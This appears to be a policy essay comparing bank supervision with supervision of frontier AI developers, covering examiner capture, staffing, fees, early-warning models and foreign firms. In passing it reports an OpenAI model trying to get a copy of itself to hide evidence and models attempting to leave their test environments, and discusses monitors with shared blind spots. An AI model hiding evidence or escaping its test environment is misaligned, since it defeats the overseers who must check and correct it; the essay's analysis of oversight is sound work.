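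Beim's evidence came from people explaining a failure after the fact, some of whom may have wanted to blame their managers. He also had no comparison group of supervisors whose banks came through the crisis well. But GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019) supports part of his account. It found that supervisors had identified underlying risks at large banks that later failed, but had not always acted on them. Beim told ProPublica that New York Fed staff had given long presentations about growing risks, and that none of the meetings ended with a decision to act.

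The New York Fed did take one of his suggestions and hired more experts. In October 2011 it recruited Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience of bank compliance, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. In the seven months before the New York Fed dismissed her, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014.

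Many of the recordings concern a deal that Goldman reported to its examiners late on a Friday in January 2012 and closed that Sunday. Banco Santander, a Spanish bank under pressure to raise its capital ratio, passed Goldman some of its shares in a Brazilian subsidiary, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Goldman would return the shares after a few years and collect a fee, which Michael Silva, the head of the Fed team, put at $40 million. Silva called the deal "legal but shady". The New York Fed's general counsel warned him not to claim powers the Fed did not have.

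Segarra then found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to obtain a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When the team raised it, a Goldman executive replied that the clause was for Goldman's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards, one examiner worried that hard questions would discourage Goldman from volunteering information, although the law required Goldman to answer them. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would not have required Goldman to do anything. It is unclear from the recordings whether anyone sent it.

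Segarra lost her job after a separate dispute over her conclusion that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. In a 40-minute meeting recorded in May 2012, Silva urged her to drop that conclusion, and she refused. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* also includes an earlier conversation in which another manager, Johnathon Kim, told her not to write "definitely" unless her colleagues agreed. The New York Fed dismissed her a week after the meeting with Silva, and says it did so because of poor performance, not her findings. A judge threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right, because the facts did not fit the statute she had relied on.

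The recordings come from one examiner at one bank, and some of her colleagues found her abrasive. The recordings aren't enough to show whether her finding was correct. They are better evidence that a team with a legal right to information can hesitate to use it. Silva had helped Beim with his review, so he knew its diagnosis before he led the team at Goldman, but he had never worked as an examiner.

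GAO's 2019 study examined the OCC's safeguards against regulatory capture. Its auditors reviewed the agency's policies, read documents from three bank examinations, analysed conflict-of-interest records from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed 69 of the staff who supervised large banks. They found that examiners did not have to document the internal discussions behind important decisions or the conversations with banks that led to them, but did have to delete drafts of key documents. The OCC had no policy of checking its own records for conflicts of interest when it put a team together. It judged the risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners moved between banks.

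The GAO study identified places where capture could happen without leaving a trace. It did not try to count captured examiners, and neither the three examinations nor the interviews were a representative sample. GAO made nine recommendations to the OCC, which accepted one, rejected five and took no position on three. GAO had already made six recommendations to the Federal Reserve in *Large Bank Supervision* (2017). In 2020 it found that the FDIC did not collect information about where departing examiners went to work, according to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture'* (2020).

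Beim and the GAO auditors seem to disagree about layers of review. GAO recommends them because one captured examiner can do less harm when others check the work. Beim found that these layers had weakened findings. Better records would help with both problems. If the first draft and the dissenting views stay on file, an outsider can later see whether reviewers corrected an examiner's mistake or talked her out of a sound conclusion.

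### People, money and computers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest government body that tests AI models. According to DSIT, the government department that runs it, AISI has more than 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 models, and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. It is about three years old and spends about £66 million a year, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint. Several of its leaders have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, according to its website. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same budget set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026).

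If AISI divided 100 specialists among six developers, each company would have about 17, within the range of the teams that the Federal Reserve assigned to its largest firms in 2014. This comparison overstates AISI's capacity to supervise, because its staff also do research and build new tests, and it has no enforcement powers. But a government could probably recruit the number of people required.

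The United States, where most of the developers are, spends much less. Mint puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at $10 million a year, less than an eighth of AISI's. If each employee cost $250,000 in salary and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. In May 2026 CAISI had voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role that fits poorly with being an independent examiner.

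Hatheway also writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates join companies. These figures measure the shortage of examiners only indirectly, because many of those graduates will never work on a frontier model and a government can rent private computers, though it would often have to rent them from Google or Microsoft, which also develop AI.

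Governments can still recruit specialists, and many of AISI's staff took a pay cut to join because they worry about the technology or want to work on its safety. That motive is valuable in an examiner, but it may not keep a team together for the five or ten years expected of a bank examiner. A supervisor also needs more than one good team, since specialists who leave for a developer take their knowledge of the supervisor's methods with them.

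### Needing the company in order to examine it

A bank examiner with some training and a calculator can use the bank's loan file to judge for herself whether a borrower is likely to repay. An examiner testing an AI model depends on the developer for much more than a file.

| What the examiner needs | Reviewing a loan | Testing whether a model can hack |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | A copy of the file | The model, which the developer will not let out of its own systems |
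| The right version | The signed contract | A version with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | Large amounts of specialised computing |
| Tools | A spreadsheet | Software that lets the model run code and use other programs |
| A way to tell if the result is sound | Payment records and the audit | Full logs, and often an engineer who can explain them |

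Equipment affects the answer as well as the cost of getting it. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. One reason is that a model can simply try again. Suppose that each attempt to break into a system costs $100 of computing and succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

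1 − 0.98ⁿ

An examiner who can afford 10 attempts, for $1,000, has an 18% chance of seeing the model succeed at least once. With 100 attempts, for $10,000, the chance is 87%. A criminal group with the larger budget would probably find an ability that the examiner had reported as absent.

Government bodies therefore accept help from developers. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Credits let the lab use the companies' models without paying. The lab will detect and track biological threats rather than examine the two companies, but a supervisor that accepted the same terms would be testing developers with resources those developers could withdraw.

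The law could remove much of this dependence by making cooperation compulsory. It could require every frontier developer to supply a version of each model without safeguards, a set amount of computing and an engineer to answer questions, even if the last report on it was unfavourable. Examiners could write the tests, run them on the company's machines and keep the logs. AISI has already published Inspect, an open-source evaluation platform that DSIT calls an international reference point. A shared tool like this would let examiners run the same test at different companies, much as a handbook lets bank examiners ask the same questions at different banks.

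Examiners would still depend on the company to some extent. Its engineers know how to get the best performance from their own model, and an examiner may not notice if they hold back. She can reduce that risk by comparing her results with the company's internal ones, if she has a right to see them.

### Bank remedies in a small field

Bank regulators usually rotate examiners to keep them from growing too close to a bank. The OCC moves the examiner in charge of each large bank every five years, but team leads can spend ten years on one subject and then another ten on a different subject at the same bank. Agencies lose knowledge when they rotate examiners. If an examiner takes six months to learn how a company works, she spends 10% of a five-year posting learning, and 25% of a two-year one. At an AI developer, every system she studied on arrival could be out of use within five years, so the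 disadvantage of a shorter posting might be smaller than these percentages suggest.

Rotating examiners among AI developers is also a problem because an examiner who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would carry one company's secrets to its closest rival. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR partly because of this risk. A supervisor could keep examiners away from architecture and training methods, and still rotate them with what they learn about security, monitoring and who makes decisions. That knowledge would be enough to answer most of the questions raised by the summer's incidents, but not to judge whether a new training method is making models harder to control.

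Moving examiners out of the company's building is a weaker option. The OCC planned to do this at large banks to reduce capture, but a new Comptroller dropped the plan as impractical in 2017, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. A model's parameters are among the most valuable things a thief could take from a developer, so AI examiners would have to do at least their most sensitive testing on site.

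US law imposes a one-year cooling-off period on departing senior bank examiners, who can't work during that time for a bank they recently examined. The rule is bearable because an examiner who can't join one bank can join another, and the banks and thrifts that the OCC supervised employed 1.3 million people in 2017. An AI specialist has perhaps ten possible employers at the frontier. A ban covering all of them would keep her out of her profession for a year, during which much of what she knew would go out of date. GAO warns that too many limits on careers and investments shrink the pool of people willing to serve. One answer is to pay specialists during the cooling-off year. A supervisor that employed its examiners for five years and paid them for a sixth year while they waited would spend 20% more on salaries, a smaller loss than the recruits it would otherwise lose.

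Conflicts of interest also arise when a supervisor hires from AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies in the summer of 2026, so a former employee may own shares that she cannot easily sell. An examiner should not hold a stake in any company she oversees, and one who owned shares in a rival would have a reason to be too strict. A supervisor could require new staff to place such shares with an independent trustee, who would sell them when a sale became possible. Until then, it could keep those staff off cases involving their former employer. These exclusions would most reduce the number of specialists available to examine the company that had trained the most of them.

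Higher pay would attract more applicants. The bank agencies set their own salaries outside the ordinary civil service scale, and the OCC covers its costs with fees from banks. An AI supervisor could do the same. Suppose it employed 200 people at an average cost of $600,000 a year and spent the same total on computing. It would need $240 million a year, or $40 million from each of six developers. That is 4% of the budget of a company spending $1 billion a year on AI research, the level at which Anthropic's proposed rules would start to apply, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

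Fees do carry a risk, as GAO notes. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, switched to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that agency after the financial crisis. The danger came from letting firms choose which supervisor to pay. If Congress set the fee and named a single supervisor, a developer could not take its money elsewhere, though it could still lobby for a lower fee.

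Independent evaluators such as METR already have some of the necessary skill, and civil service rules don't limit their pay or hiring. Hatheway notes that METR relies on developers for early access to models and accepts computing credits from them. The column in Mint doubts METR's independence and prefers AISI, a state body with no commercial interest in the result. A supervisor could address the financial ties by paying the evaluators itself and choosing which company each one examined, which would make them more like its own staff than a company's auditors. This would not ease the shortage of experts, because moving people between METR and the government does not increase their total number.

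AI tools could make each examiner more productive by searching millions of log entries for signs that a model had left its test environment. But the best tools are the developers' own products. An examiner who used an OpenAI model to review OpenAI's logs would be trusting the system she was there to check, and one OpenAI model has already tried to get a copy of itself to hide evidence. She could instead use a competitor's model and check a random sample of its conclusions by hand. If she found no problems in 300 randomly chosen entries that the tool had cleared, she could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of all the entries it cleared contained problems. This check is useful for common faults, but a serious problem could appear in only one entry in a million, which a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss.

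Record-keeping is the bank remedy that requires the least expertise. From its first day, a supervisor of AI developers could keep every draft, log its contacts with developers and preserve dissenting opinions. These records would contain valuable secrets and need strong protection, but they would let a later reviewer tell whether examiners had missed a danger or seen it and backed down.

### An industry-funded watchdog

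In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different way to pay for expertise. Industry would fund a Frontier AI Standards Body so that it could afford the people and the computing. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms, is funded by its members and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Developers would submit each model up to 30 days before release, and experts would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

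Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg's Eastland and Cook reported that the White House was already reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft, for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Developers wanted more predictable treatment after export controls in June led Anthropic to switch off two models temporarily and the government pressed OpenAI to change a third before release. Hassabis won praise from the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, who seldom agree. The accord that companies signed with the White House in September relies on outside auditors, so it did not settle whether to create a common standards body.

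The plan's best feature is that it pools money and staff. One body with salaries closer to the industry's could build a team that no single government agency in Washington has managed to build, and it could run the same tests on every developer. An essay on Lawfare, a legal website, adds that part of the organisation already exists. Every major developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk among its members. The forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, but Congress could supply all three.

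Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept the basic form in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, and concentrate on how it could go wrong. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before 2008. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but they note concerns that the board's focus can still drift as public members acquire interests of their own. They also see a security problem that FINRA never had, because an AI body's findings could be useful to an enemy and its early access to every frontier model would make it a prime target for spies.

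The paper's main remedy is for developers to pay for shared testing equipment, while nobody in the industry pays for the process that defines "safe" and "tested." This is a good division because a company gains little by weakening a computer cluster that its rivals also use, but could gain a great deal by weakening a definition. It doesn't resolve the paper's concern about talent, since neutral funders would still have to find people who understand frontier models well enough to write the definitions and who don't work for a developer.

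Graham Steele is more sceptical of self-regulation. He is a Roosevelt Institute fellow and a former Treasury assistant secretary for financial institutions (Roosevelt Institute, *Graham Steele*). His essay is titled *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. The SEC's voluntary programme for overseeing the largest American investment banks, which began in 2004, is a good example in his favour. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers both collapsed in 2008 while they were in it. The SEC's chairman ended the programme that September and said that voluntary regulation did not work.

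Hassabis can reply that the body he proposes would become compulsory and would answer to a federal agency, as FINRA does. The small number of developers is a more serious problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker matters much to its budget. If six developers shared an AI body's costs equally, each would provide a sixth of its budget, and two together could threaten a third. FINRA also enforces a long rulebook on top of the SEC's own. An AI body would have to write its rulebook with help from the firms it was about to test.

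Hassabis's plan also covers less than supervision does. Thirty days of tests before release would miss internal deployment, and a body that only ran tests would learn little about who can overrule a safety team. The body could work well as a testing laboratory for a supervisor with its own legal right to enter the company. Without such a supervisor, the most experienced testers would have no way to follow up a suspicious result.

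### Learning by supervising

Wills argues that states gain the expertise they lack by supervising. Officials who read a developer's documents, question its staff and watch its incidents every week learn things that no course teaches. On this view, a government that waits until it has enough experts before supervising will never have enough.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic and AISI's early record offer some support for this in AI. AISI built a respected team in about three years without any power to compel companies. But both organisations began with specialists who could already follow what the companies told them. An inexperienced examiner learns first from the people she is examining, who will sincerely explain why their precautions are sensible. She may pick up their assumptions along with their knowledge, which is how the cultural form of capture described by the GAO auditors begins.

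Rapid growth makes this worse. The New York Fed increased its supervision staff by 18.2% in 2009. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) warned that the influx raised operational risk, because recruits from industry can take time to develop a supervisor's perspective. The New York Fed had hundreds of existing supervisors to teach them, while a new AI supervisor would have almost none.

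An AI supervisor could borrow experienced bank examiners, who know how to tell whether a manager has really considered a risk, when an answer is evasive, and how to write a finding that a company can't get around. They don't know how to test a model, so they would have to work with engineers. The supervisor should settle beforehand who decides when team members disagree. Nobody had made this clear for specialists like Segarra, who answered both to their own managers and to the head of the team inside the bank. The engineers should also be entitled to have their technical findings recorded unchanged, even if the team's leader decides not to act on them.

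The shortage also affects every alternative to supervision. Legislators who write fixed rules need people who understand the technology, and private auditors would recruit from the same few hundred specialists. A new supervisor would lack the competence to use all of its powers at once, so Congress could phase them in. In its first year, an agency with 30 good people could preserve logs, collect incident reports and ask every developer the same question. It probably should not tell a company how to redesign its monitoring until the agency's staff have seen monitoring fail at several companies.

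## A handful of developers, some of them abroad

Bank examiners can draw on thousands of banks and hundreds of failures, but AI examiners will have few companies where they can see how monitoring fails. The small number of AI developers also makes each one harder to discipline, and some of the important ones are in countries where American officials have no authority.

### What supervisors learn from bank failures

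The United States had 4,205 insured banks and savings institutions in the third quarter of 2026, according to Protos' *US banks face $486 billion in unrealized losses*. That is less than half the 8,833 that the FDIC counted in 2005, mostly because banks have merged. *Failures and Assistance Transactions of all Institutions for the United States*, a table of FDIC figures on the St. Louis Fed's FRED site, lists 537 failures and rescues from 2008 to 2025. The number varied widely by year, with 155 in 2010 and none in 2018. By late May 2026 the table showed two more. One was Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust in Chicago, whose failure will cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $19.7 million, according to American Banker's *15 most recent bank failures*.

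With that many cases, researchers can compare banks that failed with banks that survived and look for early differences. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) does this with the accounts of most American commercial banks since 1863, including 5,120 that failed. In the data from 1959 on, bad loans at failing banks rose by an average of 10 percentage points in the five years before they failed. Their equity fell by 8 points as a share of assets, and they came to rely more on expensive funding. A bank in the worst 5% for both losses and expensive funding had a more than one in four chance of failing within three years.

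The warning signs are reliable enough to rank banks by risk. In the modern data, when one bank failed within a year and another did not, Correia and colleagues' model gave the failing bank the higher risk score 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also found that depositors and supervisors reacted slowly to these signs.

### How to fit an early-warning model

Supervisors use similar statistics to decide which banks need attention between examinations. After each examination, a bank gets a rating from 1 (best) to 5. *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003) describes a model that the FDIC adopted in 1999 to find banks rated 1 or 2 that were likely to get a 3 or worse at their next examination.

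The FDIC took 12 items from each bank's quarterly report of a year earlier, such as its equity, overdue loans and income before tax, and expressed each as a percentage of assets. It matched them with the ratings that examiners gave over the following 12 months. A computer then calculated how much weight each item should have to explain those ratings, and dropped items that had no consistent relationship with them. The FDIC applied the weights to each bank's newest report, and repeated the whole process every quarter.

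A simple model of this type has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of a downgrade and each x is an item from the accounts. The computer chooses a and the b's to give high probabilities to the banks that examiners downgraded and low ones to the rest. Suppose the result is s = −3 + 0.8 × overdue loans − 0.1 × equity, with both items as percentages of assets. A bank with 1% overdue loans and 10% equity has a score of −3.2 and a 4% chance of a downgrade. A bank with 5% overdue loans and 6% equity has a score of 0.4 and a 60% chance.

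The FDIC flagged any bank with a chance of 35% or more, and a staff member then reviewed it. The threshold was originally 30%, but the FDIC raised it after a weakening economy in 2001 produced more flags than staff could handle. FDIC OIG (2022), an evaluation by the agency's inspector general, describes quarterly reviews that still begin with a list generated by financial models.

The model worked much better when banks were in financial trouble. The table compares its forecasts with the results of examinations held four to six months after the reports it used. The percentages come from the counts that Collier and colleagues published.

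| Reports from | Banks downgraded | Banks flagged | Flagged and downgraded | Downgrades caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1,038 | 1,800 | 760 | 73% | 42% |
| 1990 | 894 | 988 | 490 | 55% | 50% |
| 1993–2002 | 2,117 | 1,367 | 338 | 16% | 25% |

In good years, examiners downgrade banks mostly for weak policies and controls, which may not affect the accounts until loans go bad. In the last period, the model was still about nine times better than guessing, but it missed five out of six downgrades. It also relied on banks to report their finances accurately. BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone, two notable failures of the time, had excellent scores because they had misstated their finances, and examiners on site uncovered the fraud.

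Even a mediocre statistical model of bank failures or downgrades needs many past cases. Cole and Gunther (1995), who compared such a model with examiners' ratings, noted that these models depend on relatively frequent failures and that the United States had historically had few.

### Learning from five companies

Frontier AI has no comparable record of failures, because none of its five to ten American developers has collapsed or caused a catastrophe. The closest events are security incidents, such as the breach of Hugging Face, that companies discovered at different times and described in their own terms.

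A supervisor can learn very little from so short a clean record. If five developers operate for three years without a catastrophe, the record covers 15 company-years. The true annual risk at each company could be as high as 18%, and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time. If 4,205 banks all survived a single year, the equivalent upper limit would be about 0.07%. (Both calculations assume that every firm has the same risk and that failures are independent.)

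One catastrophe would not teach a supervisor much either. Suppose a supervisor had recorded 20 yes-or-no facts about each of the five companies, such as whether the head of safety reports to the chief executive, and one company then had a disaster. If each answer were as random as a coin toss, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that any particular fact set that company apart from all the others, and a 72% chance that at least one of the 20 did. The supervisor would probably find something that looked like the cause, even if none of the facts had anything to do with the disaster.

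A horizontal examination of these companies would still be useful, because examiners can compare practices without a statistical model. They might ask each developer how soon its staff would know that a model under test had reached the internet. If four could show they would know within an hour and the fifth needed several days, examiners would have good grounds for pressing the slow one. They could also pass on a better method, or discover that all five used the same flawed testing software.

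Even the best of five companies may not be safe enough. If all five use AI models to monitor other AI models, and those monitors share a blind spot, comparing the companies will not reveal it. The supervisor would need a standard that did not come from the companies, such as the result of a drill in which examiners hide a known problem and see which companies find it.

Confidentiality is also harder to protect in a small group. A bank supervisor can publish the average result for 30 banks without revealing much about any of them. If an AI supervisor told five developers that two of them had failed a test, each could probably use its own result to guess the others'. Examiners may have to keep the comparison to themselves and tell each company only what it must fix.

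An AI supervisor could get more data by studying smaller, more frequent events. The FDIC's model did this by predicting downgrades, which are far more common than failures. The supervisor could treat each training run or evaluation as a separate case. Suppose six developers each monitor 2,000 evaluations a month, and a model tries to leave its test environment in one out of every thousand. The supervisor would have 144 attempts to study in a year, and could look for signs that came before them, such as a change in the model's training or a disabled safeguard.

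The developers would have to report the same events under the same definition, and officials would have to pool the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Each state could then learn from more than its own small collection of reports.

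A statistical model based on small escapes might not predict a large one. The FDIC assumed that last year's best indicators would also be next year's, and its model became much less accurate once banks' problems changed. AI models change much faster than bank loans, and a more capable model might stop making the clumsy escape attempts that a supervisor had been counting.

This lack of data does less harm than it would in banking, because bank supervisors use early-warning models largely to decide how to allocate examiners' time. The FDIC cannot keep examiners at thousands of banks, so it needs to know where to look first. With six developers, a supervisor could give each one its own team on the scale the Federal Reserve uses for the largest banks. But it would still lack a statistical basis for deciding what those teams should look for.

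### When one company is a fifth of the industry

A regulator that oversees thousands of firms can close one with little effect on the rest, but one that oversees only five has to consider how a closure would affect the firm's customers, its investors and the government's own projects. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might hurt the economy. Officials may be just as reluctant to punish frontier AI developers, because these companies also supply the military and are a source of national pride.

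An order against one developer also helps its rivals. When the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth, customers who left mostly went to other supervised banks, and nobody feared that those banks would build something dangerous as a result. The lead in frontier AI changes about every seven weeks, so a front-runner that stopped for 60 days could easily be overtaken, possibly by a less careful company.

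Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a severe accident this year and its rival has a 3% chance. A supervisor finds a fault at the careful developer and orders a halt that cuts its risk to 0.5%. If the rival speeds up to win the careful developer's customers and its risk rises to 4%, the order has made the public less safe. A supervisor can reduce this danger by checking every company for the same fault before it imposes a long halt, and by ordering them all to fix it on the same date. But it can't always wait to do this, and it can't give orders to a company abroad.

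American officials ran into this problem in the summer of 2026. Anthropic objected to the June export controls on its models, and OpenAI objected to the changes the government wanted to GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastland and Cook reported that both companies called the steps excessive for the safety problems officials had identified. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems, and shares in AI companies fell. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with ideas such as government approval of models. Officials then sped up their work on clearer rules for the industry. The administration was already reviewing a lighter plan by then, but Kimi K3 gave opponents of strict oversight a strong example.

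### Why banks accept examiners

Banks accept intrusive supervision because they need things from the state that are hard to replace. A bank needs a charter, a licence to operate from the OCC or a state. To attract ordinary savers, it needs deposit insurance from the FDIC, which repays up to $250,000 per depositor if the bank fails. It can also borrow from the Federal Reserve against its assets when cash runs short. The FDIC can start proceedings to end a bank's insurance, and few banks would keep their depositors for long after that was announced.

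Some firms ask for supervision to get these benefits. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved national trust charters for five digital asset companies, including Circle and Ripple. They accepted federal examiners in return for a national licence and the credibility that comes with it.

Firms leave a voluntary scheme, despite its benefits, when membership costs too much and leaving is easy. State-chartered banks can choose whether to join the Federal Reserve System, and until 1980 members had to keep reserves that earned no interest, while many other banks had lighter requirements. As interest rates rose in the 1970s, hundreds of members left. Congress responded by applying the Fed's reserve requirements to all banks that take deposits and letting all of them borrow from the Fed. A voluntary scheme for AI developers may likewise lose members just when supervision begins to burden them.

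### What AI developers need from the state

AI developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance. Customers don't lose their savings if a developer fails, and private investors fund the data centres. A government that wanted the kind of leverage deposit insurance gives it over banks would have to find something else that developers need.

Permission to sell is the strongest candidate. Congress could make it illegal to train or release the largest models without a licence, as it is illegal to take deposits without a charter. The June export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off two models, showed how much force such restrictions have. But a bank benefits from deposit insurance every day, whereas a developer that can already sell its models gains nothing from a new licence requirement. The developer would therefore have more reason than a bank to fight the law or look for a country without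 one.

Chips give a government a different kind of leverage. Developers need enormous numbers of them, and a few companies design or make nearly all of the most advanced ones. The United States already restricts sales to China, but American developers buy chips on the open market, and Google designs its own. Congress could require chip sellers and cloud companies to check that a buyer building a very large system had submitted to supervision. That would catch a new developer before it trained anything, but it would be much less useful against a company that already had its chips.

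Government contracts give the state less leverage over developers than they seem to. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is little compared with the tens of billions of dollars that the leading developers raise from investors. The government can also come to depend on developers. An army that relies on a developer's model has a reason not to want another agency to suspend it.

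Developers want some things that only a government can give. OpenAI and others have asked for one set of national rules in place of many state laws, and the original FRONTIER Act would have gone some way towards that. Congress could offer protection from state laws only to companies that accept examiners. It could also limit their liability for accidents, as it did for nuclear plant operators in 1957, in return for insurance and inspections. Either benefit would be valuable every year, so it would resemble deposit insurance more than a contract does.

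Protection would also bring the main drawback of deposit insurance. Savers with insured deposits have little reason to check whether their bank is reckless, so supervisors have to do it for them. A developer that no longer feared lawsuits would have less reason to be careful, and the public would depend more on supervisors. Limits on liability would therefore not be worthwhile unless supervisors already had the staff and powers to make up for the lost caution. A single national rulebook would reduce caution less, provided that its rules are strong.

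### How banking deals with foreign firms

A bank that works in several countries has a home supervisor where it is based and host supervisors in the other countries where it does business. The division of work between them grew out of bank failures. In June 1974 German officials closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades, while banks in New York were still waiting for dollars it owed them. Central bank governors from the main financial centres set up the Basel Committee by the end of that year.

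In 1975 the committee agreed the Basel Concordat, which says that no foreign bank office should escape supervision and divides responsibility between the home and host countries. The committee revised it in 1983, after the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano collapsed with large debts in a Luxembourg company that nobody had properly supervised. Under the revised version, the home supervisor should oversee the bank's worldwide business as a whole. The Concordat is not a treaty, and no court enforces it. It works because each country controls entry to its own market and most want their banks to be welcome elsewhere.

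The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) showed how a firm could exploit this division. BCCI had its legal base in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, ran much of its business from London, and operated in about 70 countries. Luxembourg was the natural home supervisor, but nearly all of the bank's activity was elsewhere. Until 1987, different accounting firms audited the Luxembourg and Cayman parts, so neither firm saw the whole bank. Several supervisors then formed a group to share information, but they still relied heavily on information from the bank and its auditors.

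In June 1991 the accountants Price Waterhouse reported fraud on a huge scale at BCCI to the Bank of England, and regulators in several countries closed the bank on 5 July. BCCI had also secretly controlled a bank in Washington, although its associates had assured the Federal Reserve that it would not. The problem was that each of BCCI's supervisors could see only part of the bank and had some reason to think that another was watching the rest.

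Host countries then became more demanding. A 1991 US law requires foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening an office, and the Fed generally must find that a capable home authority supervises the whole group. In 1992 the Basel Committee adopted minimum standards that let a host country restrict or refuse a bank whose home supervision is inadequate.

The United States later went further, because even a good home supervisor may put its own country's depositors first in a crisis. In 2014, while Tarullo was a governor, the Federal Reserve adopted a rule requiring any foreign bank with at least $50bn of American assets outside its branches to put its American subsidiaries under a local holding company. That company must hold its own capital and take American stress tests. Foreign banks complained that this trapped money they might need elsewhere. The European Union later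 adopted a similar requirement for large foreign banks.

### Applying these devices to foreign AI

The banking methods work only if a firm wants to enter a country and has something to lose there. The table shows how they apply to Mistral, a French developer that wants American customers, to a Chinese developer that serves users from within China, and to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

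| Banking device | French developer | Chinese service run from abroad | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to enter | Workable, since the company wants contracts and an office | Officials can block apps and payments, but some users will get round this | No company needs permission |
| Reliance on a home supervisor | Plausible, since the EU has legal powers | Weak, since Chinese rules focus on public services | Useful only before release |
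| Local company with its own resources | Workable | Only if the developer values the market enough | Cloud companies could be a partial substitute |

The EU is Mistral's home supervisor, and the United States would be a host supervisor. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American supervisor could rely on some of this work and ask the Commission to share its results, much as bank supervisors do.

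The same law makes the EU a host supervisor for OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers, because it applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts a model on the European market. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose a systemic risk, and their developers have to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Developers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there. The representative keeps documents and answers officials but, unlike a foreign bank's American holding company, does not hold a reserve of money.

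The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission would therefore probably have had no right to examine OpenAI's unreleased prototype before the Hugging Face breach, though a home supervisor with access to the company's internal work could have examined it. The EU can examine the products that American companies sell in Europe, but it depends on the US government for information about the companies' internal work.

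Countries may also write rules that don't fit together. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states could define training compute differently, so that one state's law covers a model but a similar law in another state doesn't. Developers would then have an incentive to stay just below each limit. Bank regulators spent decades working on common definitions of capital to reduce the same problem between countries.

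A Chinese AI company has a home supervisor of a kind. Under rules that took effect in 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules focus on content and public services, and do not cover research that a company keeps to itself. The Fed must ask whether a foreign bank's home country supervises its whole business. An American official asking the same about Moonshot would have little reason to say yes.

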